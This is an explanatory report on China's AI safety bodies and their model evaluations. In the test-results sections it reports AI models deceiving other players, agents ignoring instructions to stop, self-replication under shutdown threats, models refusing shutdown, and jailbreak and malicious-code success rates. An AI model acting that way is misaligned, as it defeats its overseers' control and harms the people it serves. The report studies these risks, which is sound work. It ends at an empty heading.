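# China's AI safety institutions and what they offer international engagement

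## Who works on AI safety in China, and whom do they answer to?

In China, a small group of institutions, rather than a single agency, works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence: two laboratories funded by city governments, a research institute inside the industry ministry, policy centres at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Concordia AI, an organisation outside the state. Since February 2025, a national network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has brought several of them together under one name for meetings abroad. These bodies test AI models, help to write standards, advise officials and talk to foreign experts. The ministries and the Communist Party, above them, hold the power to make rules.

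They all work on frontier AI safety, which addresses severe risks from the most capable AI systems. Someone could use such a system to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or people could lose control of it, meaning they could no longer direct, correct or stop it. Chinese research on these risks is growing, mostly at universities. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia AI's count of 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025.

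The Chinese word for safety, anquan (安全), also means security, and in official use it includes political security. A call for AI anquan may therefore concern a model that helps with a pathogen, leaks personal data or criticises the Party. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do AI safety work, notes that Party documents calling for safe and controllable AI have historically meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese political language, warns foreigners against assuming that both sides mean the same thing. It cites standards of March 2025 that require developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. Kwan Yee Ng was more hopeful in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk on behalf of Concordia AI. She said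 developers already have to register their models and assess them for safety, so a regulator who became worried about biological weapons could add that risk to the assessment. Both views can be right, because the system exists mainly for political control but officials could also use it for other purposes.

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI for risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in late 2023. Their core tasks are technical research (above all, testing models for dangerous abilities), standards, and cooperation at home and abroad. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). China has built no comparable institute. CnAISDA, which describes itself as the Chinese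 counterpart, is a network of bodies that existed before it.

Diplomats call talks between governments track 1, and talks between unofficial experts, whose conclusions may then reach their governments, track 2. China and the United States held track 1 talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026 they announced a new dialogue. A typical track 2 meeting took place in early 2026 on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference. Concordia AI and two Tsinghua centres joined groups from Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, to discuss how to manage a crisis caused by advanced AI, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #26*.

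### The kinds of institution

The city-backed laboratories are the largest builders of technology in the group. The Beijing city government and the science ministry fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The Shanghai city government funds the Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020. Directors tend to come from research and business. Shanghai's first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded the computer-vision company SenseTime, and his successor, Zhou Bowen, had spent many years at IBM. Both laboratories exist mainly to advance Chinese AI, and their safety researchers have the same funders as the colleagues who develop it.

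The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Its experts contribute to policy and legislation and often publish articles that set out the ministry's view. CAICT also runs tests for companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an open invitation to firms to register, and Elmgren and Guest heard from several experts that firms take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products. CAICT therefore has to satisfy both the companies it tests and a ministry that promotes industry.

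University centres have a looser chain of command, but the Party still has extensive control over how Chinese universities hire, govern themselves and set research priorities, and university presidents are generally Party officials. Professors are also one of the main ways policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, as Singer and colleagues explain, and some advise senior leaders directly. A centre's influence depends a good deal on who runs it. At Tsinghua, the leading figures are Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council (China's cabinet), and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

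CnAISDA is a network that relies on its members for almost everything. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, October 2025) found that it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. Its place in the state is uncertain. Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy published after the May 2026 summit, that he was told CnAISDA comes under the country's planning commission, although it is not formally part of the government.

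Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise, meaning a business with a public purpose. It has no parent ministry or city government, so it has to find its own money and projects. It also has to find partners, since an outside group can do little alone in Chinese policy, and it has worked with both CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. It is better known abroad than its size would suggest. Ng, for instance, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey of AI risks.

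| Body | Type | Parent | Main work | Foreign role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | City-backed laboratory | Shanghai city government | Builds and tests AI models | Senior staff attend international safety meetings |
| BAAI | City-backed laboratory | Beijing city government, with science ministry funds | AI research, model testing, a major annual conference | Brings Chinese and foreign scientists together |
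| CAICT | Ministry institute | MIIT | Tests models, advises on policy, leads an industry alliance | Possible partner for foreign testers |
| Tsinghua policy centres | University centres | Tsinghua University | Policy research and advice | Regular track 2 talks |
| CnAISDA | Network | Unclear; reportedly the planning commission | Represents China abroad, advises government | Counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |
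| Concordia AI | Social enterprise | None | Research, risk monitoring, meetings | Track 2 talks and international reports |

These six are not the whole field, and the bodies that are easiest to meet do not necessarily have the best access to the leadership. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, has written in detail about loss of control and addressed the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, on AI in 2018. Few of the experts in the table have that kind of access. But the laboratory has close ties to the Chinese military, so Elmgren and Guest judge it a less suitable partner for foreigners.

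### The officials above them

Political power in China rests with the Party, and the ministries that deal with AI report to Party commissions, small groups of top leaders who oversee a field. The ministries and regulators write nearly all the rules, with direction and approval from the commissions and the State Council. Sheehan cautions that outsiders can only partly see the rivalries between these offices, and that any description of the system is partly informed guesswork.

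The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator. It is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The CAC led the writing of China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels for AI-made content. It also supervises TC260, the committee that drafts AI safety standards. For years the CAC worried mainly about politically unwelcome content. Since about 2024, it and its subordinate bodies have also taken up cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the regulator has flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

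The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, approaches AI from an economic perspective. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed how far China had fallen behind, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this role, and it is unclear how the coordination works. The NDRC's public task is to lead "AI+", the national drive to spread AI through the economy. But in its 2026 work report, the NDRC also calls for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

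MIIT promotes the use of AI in industry and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules, largely through CAICT. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other agencies also issued measures on the ethical review of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology led China's first national AI plan in 2017 but has since stepped back from regulation. It now serves as the office of a Party commission on science and technology, which makes it a likely route for scientific advice to reach top leaders. The foreign ministry, where the Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy, handles diplomacy.

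The conflict is usually between officials who prioritize control and officials who promote adoption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces how the balance between them has shifted since 2017. The CAC tightened control when the leadership felt technologically strong and the economy was growing, as in 2020–2022, and the planners gained influence when China felt behind and growth was weak. The 2023 generative AI rules show this shift happening within a few months. The CAC's April draft required developers to guarantee that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. After scholars and companies objected, the July version was softer. The NDRC, the state planning agency, signed it directly after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies, an order that Chinese officials read as a sign of rank.

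By 2025 China had strong AI companies but a weak economy, and recent policy tries to serve both the camp that wants faster development and the camp that wants stronger security. When the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued a policy on AI agents in May 2026, Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) described it as a familiar formula that combines the two goals.

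Frontier AI safety fits awkwardly into this contest. Those who prioritize control built their tools for political content, and those who promote adoption have reason to see extra tests as a cost to Chinese firms. Many policymakers also seem less alarmed than the scientists. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they see AI as powerful but governable. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) counts at least eight Chinese agencies with a stake in frontier AI safety, plus CnAISDA, and finds that Beijing still lacks an evaluator of frontier risks with clear authority. It finds that Washington has no single institution responsible for evaluating these risks either.

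### What would count as influence and independence

Governments can negotiate about a technical danger only if they have people who understand it and leaders who listen to those people. For the Geneva talks in 2024, the United States sent some of its most technical AI officials to discuss safety. China's delegation included the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry, but the foreign ministry's department for North America led it, and it came with other priorities. The talks stalled. Disagreement between the two governments might have stalled them anyway, but the American specialists had few Chinese specialists to talk to. Sheehan sees this as part of a wider pattern in which the Chinese best placed to deal with Americans often have little power at home, while those with power often have little experience of dealing with foreigners or little wish to do so.

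China has had experts who bridged that gap before. From the 1980s on, a group of weapons scientists, military officers and diplomats specialised in nuclear arms control, and they helped bring China into the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it signed in 1996. The main question is whether today's AI specialists have comparable influence and independence, and a fair answer must judge both groups by the same criteria.

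Influence is the power to change what a government or company decides, not just to be heard or quoted. An expert's concern appearing in a Party decision or a leader's speech is the easiest sign of influence to find, but also the weakest. In July 2024 a major Party meeting, the Third Plenum, called for a system to supervise AI anquan. Ng considered this one of the strongest public signals of concern among top leaders, and noted that the text placed AI beside biosecurity and natural disasters. But Singer and colleagues point out that the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. The wording is broad enough that both experts on loss of control and officials who had never thought about the subject could count it as a success.

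New instruments, such as a standard, a compulsory test or a working group with a budget, are better evidence of experts' influence because somebody has to draft them and carry them out. They can still go unused, so it matters whether anyone applies them and whether the experts in question helped create them. The most convincing sign is a changed decision that involves a loss, such as a company delaying a profitable model or a ministry accepting slower adoption because specialists warned of a danger. Leaders often adopt advice that already suits them, so the advice is more likely to have made the difference when they accept a loss to follow it.

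Independence is the freedom to choose questions, publish findings and disagree with the official position. It doesn't always come with influence. An institute inside a ministry may regularly shape rules without ever contradicting the minister, and an outside group may speak freely but have no effect. The first things to check are who appoints and can remove the director, who funds the organisation, and whether it could survive losing one funder. A stricter test is whether it publishes unwelcome results. CAICT, for example, has usually published its safety scores without naming the companies, according to Concordia AI, so the public learns something about the industry but not how any particular company performed.

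Open disagreement with Beijing is the hardest sign of independence to find, and disagreement with others is easily mistaken for it. When CnAISDA was launched, Fu Ying publicly challenged Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who warns that releasing powerful models openly could be dangerous. She argued that openness makes problems easier to detect. This was a real argument with a leading scientist, but it also defended the way China's best-known AI companies release their models, so it doesn't show independence from Beijing.

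## What safety research do the Shanghai and Beijing laboratories do?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests AI models for dangerous abilities, writes guidance on when a model is too risky to release, and tries to train models that behave more safely. In Beijing, BAAI and a separate institute led by the scientist Zeng Yi each do some of this work.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the TC260 group that works on AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI. The laboratory's latest risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), lists him among its 21 authors. Directors often add their names to papers, so he may not have run any tests himself, but the head of a laboratory that develops AI has put his name to a report on how dangerous such systems can be. The laboratory's safety researchers have a Center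 for Safe and Trustworthy AI, and Zhou's publication list at Tsinghua credits the report's first edition to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) at that center.

The laboratory has also produced benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. SALAD-Bench checks whether a model produces toxic content, helps with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, or tries to manipulate people. FLAMES checks how well a model's answers fit human values.

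Some of the laboratory's researchers also write for officials. Wang Yingchun published a commentary on the CAC's website about a government framework for AI safety. According to the state newspaper China Daily, he said the framework's main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap". Regulators tend to publish commentaries that support them, so this shows little more than that the laboratory's experts get a hearing.

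The laboratory sums up its approach as the "AI-45° Law". On a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other, a 45-degree line represents the two increasing at the same rate, and the laboratory wants AI development to stay close to that line. Despite its name, the law is a goal, and nobody can measure how far a given model is from the line because capability and safety have no common unit.

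In practice, the idea mostly affects how the researchers train models. Shanghai AI Lab's safety group, AI45Lab, describes the change as a move from "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI". It wants safety to be part of a model from the start, whereas developers often train a capable model first and then add safeguards. Bao, Chen and colleagues tried this with SafeWork-R1, which they built by giving an existing Alibaba model further training and adding checks on the individual steps of its reasoning. On safety benchmarks, it scored 46.54% better on average than the original model, with no loss of general ability. It also did well on safety compared with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, two leading American models of the time. The researchers then repeated the process with three other existing models.

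This is decent evidence that safety training doesn't have to make a model less useful. But a model with weak safeguards has a lot of room to improve, and its builders chose the benchmarks. A better score on harmful requests is also weak evidence of whether people could keep control of a much more capable system.

The 45-degree picture also leaves open the hardest decision, which is whether a laboratory should slow capability down when it advances faster than safety, or spend more on safety and hope to catch up. This makes the picture easy to accept for a government that wants both development and security. The laboratory's risk framework is more specific, because it sets out conditions under which a developer should stop.

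### How the risk framework works

The laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and the second in July 2026. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, added a companion for models that anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the six stages of the main framework. Developers first identify the risks, which fall into four groups: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks such as AI agents colluding. They then set thresholds, test the model, decide how serious the risk is and reduce it. The last stage is governance, in which committees and review boards inside the company make sure the other stages are carried out.

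The thresholds are either red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, or yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model could contribute to such an outcome. To set these thresholds, the evaluators describe how the harm could come about, considering where people would use the model (the deployment environment), who or what could cause the harm (the threat source), and what the model would need to be able to do (the enabling capability).

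The results place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can release a green model normally and monitor it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled access. For example, the company might verify users' identities, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and monitor where customers deploy it. With a red model, the developer should suspend development, release or both until the risk is lower.

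For persuasion, for example, the outcome to avoid is large-scale harmful manipulation. This would require someone who wants it, such as a group hoping to swing an election, a way for the model to reach people, such as social media accounts that nobody checks, and a model that is good at changing minds. The laboratory tests only the last of these. A model holds a conversation with a person or another model, and the researchers score how far the other side's opinion moves. The model is rated green if the opinion hardly moves. A significant shift puts it in the yellow zone, because it has an ability that the harmful scenario requires. Most of the models in the first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) were in the yellow zone.

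A very high persuasion score would not be enough to put a model in the red zone, because somebody must also judge who would use the model and where, which the score doesn't cover. The score is also a rough guide to harm, since clear and honest explanations change people's minds too. Some of the tests measure how well a model persuades another AI model, and those results may not carry over to humans.

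The yellow zone's call for controlled deployment is also hard to put into practice, because 13 of the 18 models in the 2025 tests were already free to download. The developers of these open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run and change the model on their own computers. The developer can't see what people do with it or take it back.

Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can block abusive users even if the model has dangerous abilities. Once the weights are public, the only safeguard left is the model's safety training, which people can undo. One skilled team can then publish an unsafe version for everyone else. So evaluators should test the most dangerous version that a well-equipped group could make from the weights, even if the released version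 behaves well.

They add a fourth consideration, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It depends, for instance, on whether companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying. A release becomes unacceptable when the other three considerations together exceed what society can absorb. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to judgement, and a company eager to release a model can always argue that society is resilient enough. An open model also reaches every country at once, so the limit should arguably depend on what the least prepared country can absorb.

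The recommended scrutiny also depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. A model well below them needs only light checks, on the grounds that it adds little to what people can already do. This reasoning is partly right, but an open model lacks the monitoring that comes with a closed one, so the two can pose different risks even if their abilities are the same. Small increases in risk can also add up over many releases, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

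Their most debatable decision was to leave loss of control out of the companion. They found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely than closed release, and they plan to add the risk if such evidence appears. The main framework still has a red line for it. But they also stress that nobody can recall an open model. If a model turned out to be hard to control, being able to switch off every copy would matter a great deal.

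It is also unclear who has to follow the Shanghai framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve developers that had published their own safety policies. None was Chinese, though the list included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Such a policy is at least a promise by the company that decides whether to release a model, whereas the Shanghai framework is advice from a laboratory and a social enterprise to companies that neither controls.

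Z.AI's role as co-author of the companion is therefore a step forward. When the company released its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it cited the danger of misuse and let selected security partners test the model first. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is roughly what the companion recommends for the yellow zone, but the release came three months before the companion, so the companion can't have caused Z.AI to take this approach.

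### What the tests found

The laboratory has used the framework in two main rounds of tests. In the 2025 round, its researchers tested 18 models available by 10 July. Eight came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, nine from American companies and one from Mistral AI in France. For the 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues chose 13 newer models available by the end of January. Eight came from six Chinese companies, not including DeepSeek, and five from American ones.

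None of the laboratory's own models is on either list, perhaps because they were not advanced enough. Its risk reports would still be more convincing if they included results for its own models alongside those for other developers' models.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | What the February 2026 edition added |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green | Harder and more realistic attack scenarios |
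| Biological and chemical | Could not rule out yellow for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Newer reasoning models are much more persuasive |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A little bad training data can make a model broadly dishonest |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green | Agents can pick up unsafe habits from their memory and tools |
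| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Tests with scarce resources and threats of shutdown |
| Collusion between agents | No zone given | No update |

No model crossed a red line in 2025, but newer models had gradually worse safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. The models that reached the yellow zone for deception and self-replication were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Self-replication here means a model copying itself and the software it needs onto another machine without human supervision.

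The laboratory tests how much a model could help a human hacker and what attacks it could carry out by itself. For the first test, researchers give the model exercises in which it has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. For the second, they have it attack simulated systems from start to finish. Liu and colleagues added 17 complex scenarios to the second test, which now has 32 environments. They report that models solve easy and medium exercises quickly but fail those that need long planning, and seldom recover when their first attempt goes wrong.

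Findings like these go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and the newest models they tested were almost a year old by December 2026. Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The green results for hacking are therefore best read as a record of where models stood in mid-2025.

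In research on deception, Liu and colleagues found that when just 1–5% of a model's training data was flawed, the model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects as well. Removing some of the flawed data helped only slightly. The finding matters to any company that trains its models on user feedback, because some of that feedback is bound to be bad.

The category "uncontrolled AI research" is harder to interpret. In 2025, the researchers defined it as a test for models that appear to follow their developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. In 2026, Liu and colleagues added tests of agents that change their own behaviour as they store memories and build tools. They also observed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where contact with other agents did not seem to make them less safe. This research is worthwhile, but none of it measures how well a model can do AI research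 without people, which is what the category's name suggests, so a green result in 2025 gives no reassurance about that ability.

The 2026 edition also covers ways to reduce the risks. Extra training cut the opinion-shift scores in the persuasion tests by up to 62.36%, again without making the models less capable. The researchers had less success with agents. Reminding an agent to be safe gave only superficial protection against the unsafe habits it had picked up.

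The biggest gap is in biological and chemical risks, which are among the most serious the laboratory covers and the ones on which its evidence was weakest. In 2025 the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and they wrote that a firmer answer would take detailed threat modelling, which means studying who might use a model to do harm and how. Seven months later the laboratory updated five other areas but not this one. The 2026 overview table also has no column for risk zones, so readers can't easily see whether a model moved from green to yellow.

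### BAAI and Zeng Yi's institute

BAAI, which opened in 2018, has been more important to frontier safety as a host than for its own research. It holds an annual conference and helped organise a dialogue in Beijing in March 2024, where senior Chinese and Western researchers agreed on red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. A year later the Shanghai laboratory was testing models for self-replication, though it may have got the idea elsewhere, since the idea was common among safety researchers by then. BAAI's foreign ties have become harder to maintain since the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it.

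BAAI also tests models and runs a public evaluation platform called FlagEval. Singer and colleagues list BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory among the CnAISDA members that have done substantial work on safety evaluations. The three bodies test for problems ranging from answers that hurt China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of the tests are sometimes unclear. That judgement is partly out of date for the Shanghai laboratory, which published its first full risk report, of about 90 pages, a month later. BAAI has a weaker claim to be a serious evaluator of frontier risks, and its value to foreign scientists lies more in the people it can bring together.

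The research interests of Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance are closer to the Shanghai laboratory's. Zeng also works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, and was a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI when he spoke at a safety forum in Shanghai in July 2024, according to Concordia AI. His institute publishes its code under the name Beijing-AISI, which foreigners could easily mistake for the name of a national AI safety institute.

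In February 2026, Zeng's team published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests covering 94 categories. Some are basic, such as privacy and hate speech. Others concern particular industries, or newer dangers such as robots, AI in scientific research, and loss of control. The team tested 22 models from seven families, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the main American ones. It also checked how well the models held up when users tried to get around their safeguards.

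Nearly all the models did well on the basic categories and much worse on the newer ones. Agents sometimes pursued a goal so persistently that they ignored human instructions to stop. In strategy games, models deceived other players without being told to. Some revealed restricted scientific knowledge when asked ordinary research questions. Tong and colleagues think developers have trained their models to avoid forbidden words and topics without teaching them to consider the consequences of their actions. If so, China's content rules may have made models superficially better behaved but done little to reduce frontier risks.

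Anthropic's Claude models were the safest overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT families close behind. Meta's Llama models seemed safe when users asked for harmful things directly but did far worse under deliberate attack. One result casts some doubt on the idea that safety and capability can rise together. The version of V3.2 that DeepSeek made for long reasoning was less safe on several measures than the ordinary version. This suggests that safety falls behind unless somebody works on it, even when two models share the same basic design. It doesn't refute the AI-45° Law, which is about what developers should aim for.

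A Beijing institute ranks American models first and names a weakness in a well-known Chinese one, which Chinese companies may not welcome. CAICT's published scores, by contrast, are usually anonymous. The institute's findings are still much less sensitive than criticism of a ministry would be.

Tong and colleagues call the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 report valuable, but they group it with other evaluations that, in their view, concentrate on known dangers, lack fine detail and rely too much on existing test data. Their own approach has the opposite weakness of spreading its data thinly, since tens of thousands of data points and results over 94 categories come to a few hundred each. That is enough to find weak spots, but probably not enough to tell whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A ranking also only compares models with one another, so the safest could still be dangerous.

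### What the paper counts miss

These reports are part of a larger body of Chinese work. Concordia AI's count of frontier safety papers was almost 60% higher in April 2026 than in June 2025, but this compares only two months, and output can jump before a big conference. The increase also doesn't show that safety's share of Chinese AI research grew, because the field as a whole may have grown just as fast.

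Every paper counts equally in the total. In 2024, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* highlighted one paper on whether a strong model could deceive a weaker one that supervises it, and another on which layers of a model matter most for its safety. Each would add one to the total, as would the Shanghai laboratory's tests of 18 models on seven risks. The total also doesn't measure the quality of the work, or whether any developer trained or released a model differently because of it.

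Some useful work never becomes a paper. At a forum in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, the organisers presented five results, including technical tools, grading standards and emergency plans (Wang and Gao, 2026, *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*). An emergency plan that a ministry adopted would matter more than dozens of papers, but it wouldn't appear in a count of publications.

### How the work compares with foreign institutes

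The British and American institutes test models for their ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the Shanghai laboratory covers the same ground and more. Its hacking tests look comparable in ambition, and its work on deception addresses questions that Western researchers also study. Its work on biology is weaker. Evaluators need to test both what a model knows about dangerous organisms and whether it would make a real difference to someone trying to cause harm, and the laboratory has said that it still needs to do more of the second kind of testing.

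Access to the models is a bigger difference. The British and American institutes test models through the companies that make them, as Singer and colleagues explain, while the Shanghai researchers chose models that were already available. Testing released models is enough to warn the public and show how risks are changing, but it comes too late to influence whether a company releases the model. Z.AI's early testing of GLM-5.3 shows that Chinese companies can give outsiders access before a release if they want to.

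The laboratory can, however, download open-weight models in full and study their internals, which outsiders usually can't do with closed American models. Most leading Chinese models are open, so the laboratory is well placed to run the demanding worst-case tests that Tse and colleagues call for, without needing anyone's permission.

A foreign institute could repeat many of the laboratories' experiments without a formal agreement with China. The Shanghai researchers used Inspect, a free testing program from the British institute, for part of their 2025 tests, and they took their hacking exercises from a public benchmark. Zeng's team has put its tests online.

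There is less sign that anyone has. According to Zhou's publication list, unnamed international AI safety institutions have adopted the 2025 report by Chen and colleagues. The Shanghai and Beijing teams have tested several of the same model families, including Claude, GPT and Qwen, but they used different questions and scoring methods, so neither set of results confirms the other. The Shanghai persuasion results would be better supported if the British institute ran the same test on the same models and also put most of them in the yellow zone.

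## How do CAICT and the standards committee test models and draft rules?

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, and TC260, the standards committee, work more closely with regulators than the laboratories do. Most of what they publish is voluntary, but one of them often takes up a technical concern before it becomes a rule.

### How CAICT serves its ministry

The response to a security scare in early 2026 gives a fair idea of how MIIT, its institute CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance divide the work. OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, had spread quickly in China. On 5 February, MIIT used its vulnerability database to warn of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. CAICT researchers, working with two universities, disclosed a flaw in the program and published a fix. The AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads, collected good practice from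 cloud companies and ran security tests, according to Concordia AI.

CAICT also helps fill in the details of MIIT's rules. The ethics measures of April 2026 require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they start. CAICT and another standards institute plan to write the supporting standards, including how committees should assess risk and what skills reviewers need. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that CAICT may also open a centre to carry out reviews for other organisations. CAICT would then both help write the standards and review projects. The measures offer some protection by barring any centre from doing both the initial review and the extra expert review of the same high-risk project.

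CAICT sees safety as necessary for industry to grow. Its 2025 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, describes AI development as a flywheel that needs a "safety core" to keep turning well. The report also says AI is harder to test than ordinary software because the risks take more forms, the defences are still experimental, and older management systems don't suit it.

### What CAICT's evaluations found

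CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024, and the alliance helps persuade companies to take part. For the 2026 round, companies could register for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI. The tests cover five categories: AI models, the platforms developers use to build them, applications such as AI smartphones, AI tools for security work, and infrastructure. CAICT usually publishes scores without names, so a company can advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one.

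The original benchmark was broad enough to include a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The results CAICT published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, which is when a model makes things up. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* gives hallucination results for 15 models, all of which hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but later corrected himself because he had missed a detailed set of tests on models that write code.

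CAICT ran those tests in July 2025 on 15 open-source models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. People without expertise who described the program they wanted in ordinary language got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get around their safeguards. They resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, according to AI Safety in China.

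In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory rated every model it tested green for cyber offence. The results are compatible because the laboratory tested whether models could carry out attacks, while CAICT mainly tested whether they would refuse to write harmful code. A model can be too weak to break into a well-defended network and still give a beginner working malware. CAICT's numbers don't show how much this helps the beginner, who might have found similar code online. Better refusals would offer limited protection because all 15 models were open.

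In 2025, CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model produced three times as much harmful content when users tried to trick it. In a joint test that year with the payments company Ant Group, CAICT examined both DeepSeek R1's answers and the reasoning it wrote while working them out. CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which it called a "new type of content security risk".

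In February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which reversed the narrowing of 2025. It added a frontier category that includes deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance. Concordia AI considers this the most comprehensive overhaul of the benchmark so far.

Testing has changed more slowly. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI found it unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

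### Why CAICT gives loss of control a low priority

In November 2025, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that accepts loss of control as a real risk but gives it medium-to-low priority. The report ranks risks by how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Serious, likely risks that already appear in today's systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots get medium priority because they are common but do less damage. Losing control of a future system with human-level general abilities would be extremely harmful, but CAICT thinks this is unlikely in the near term and that the technology is immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation, as AI Safety in China explains.

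This is a reasonable way to divide a limited testing budget, and many experts outside China would rank the risks similarly. But the maturity and likelihood criteria both lower the priority of a danger that hasn't arrived yet, even if the defences would take years to build. The ranking also depends on a forecast that can go out of date. Ten months later, TC260 described models that had refused to shut down and broken into real computer systems.

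The omission of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from the report, CAICT's main safety report of the year, is harder to defend. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had already publicly stressed the importance of these risks. Three days after the report came out, the State Council published a white paper on arms control that warned of growing risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, though its section on biology didn't mention AI.

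The governance report that ChinAI summarised had four authors, who came from CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Working with the ministries probably helps CAICT's ideas reach officials, but it also makes CAICT's reports less likely to depart far from what the ministries already think.

### What the companies promised

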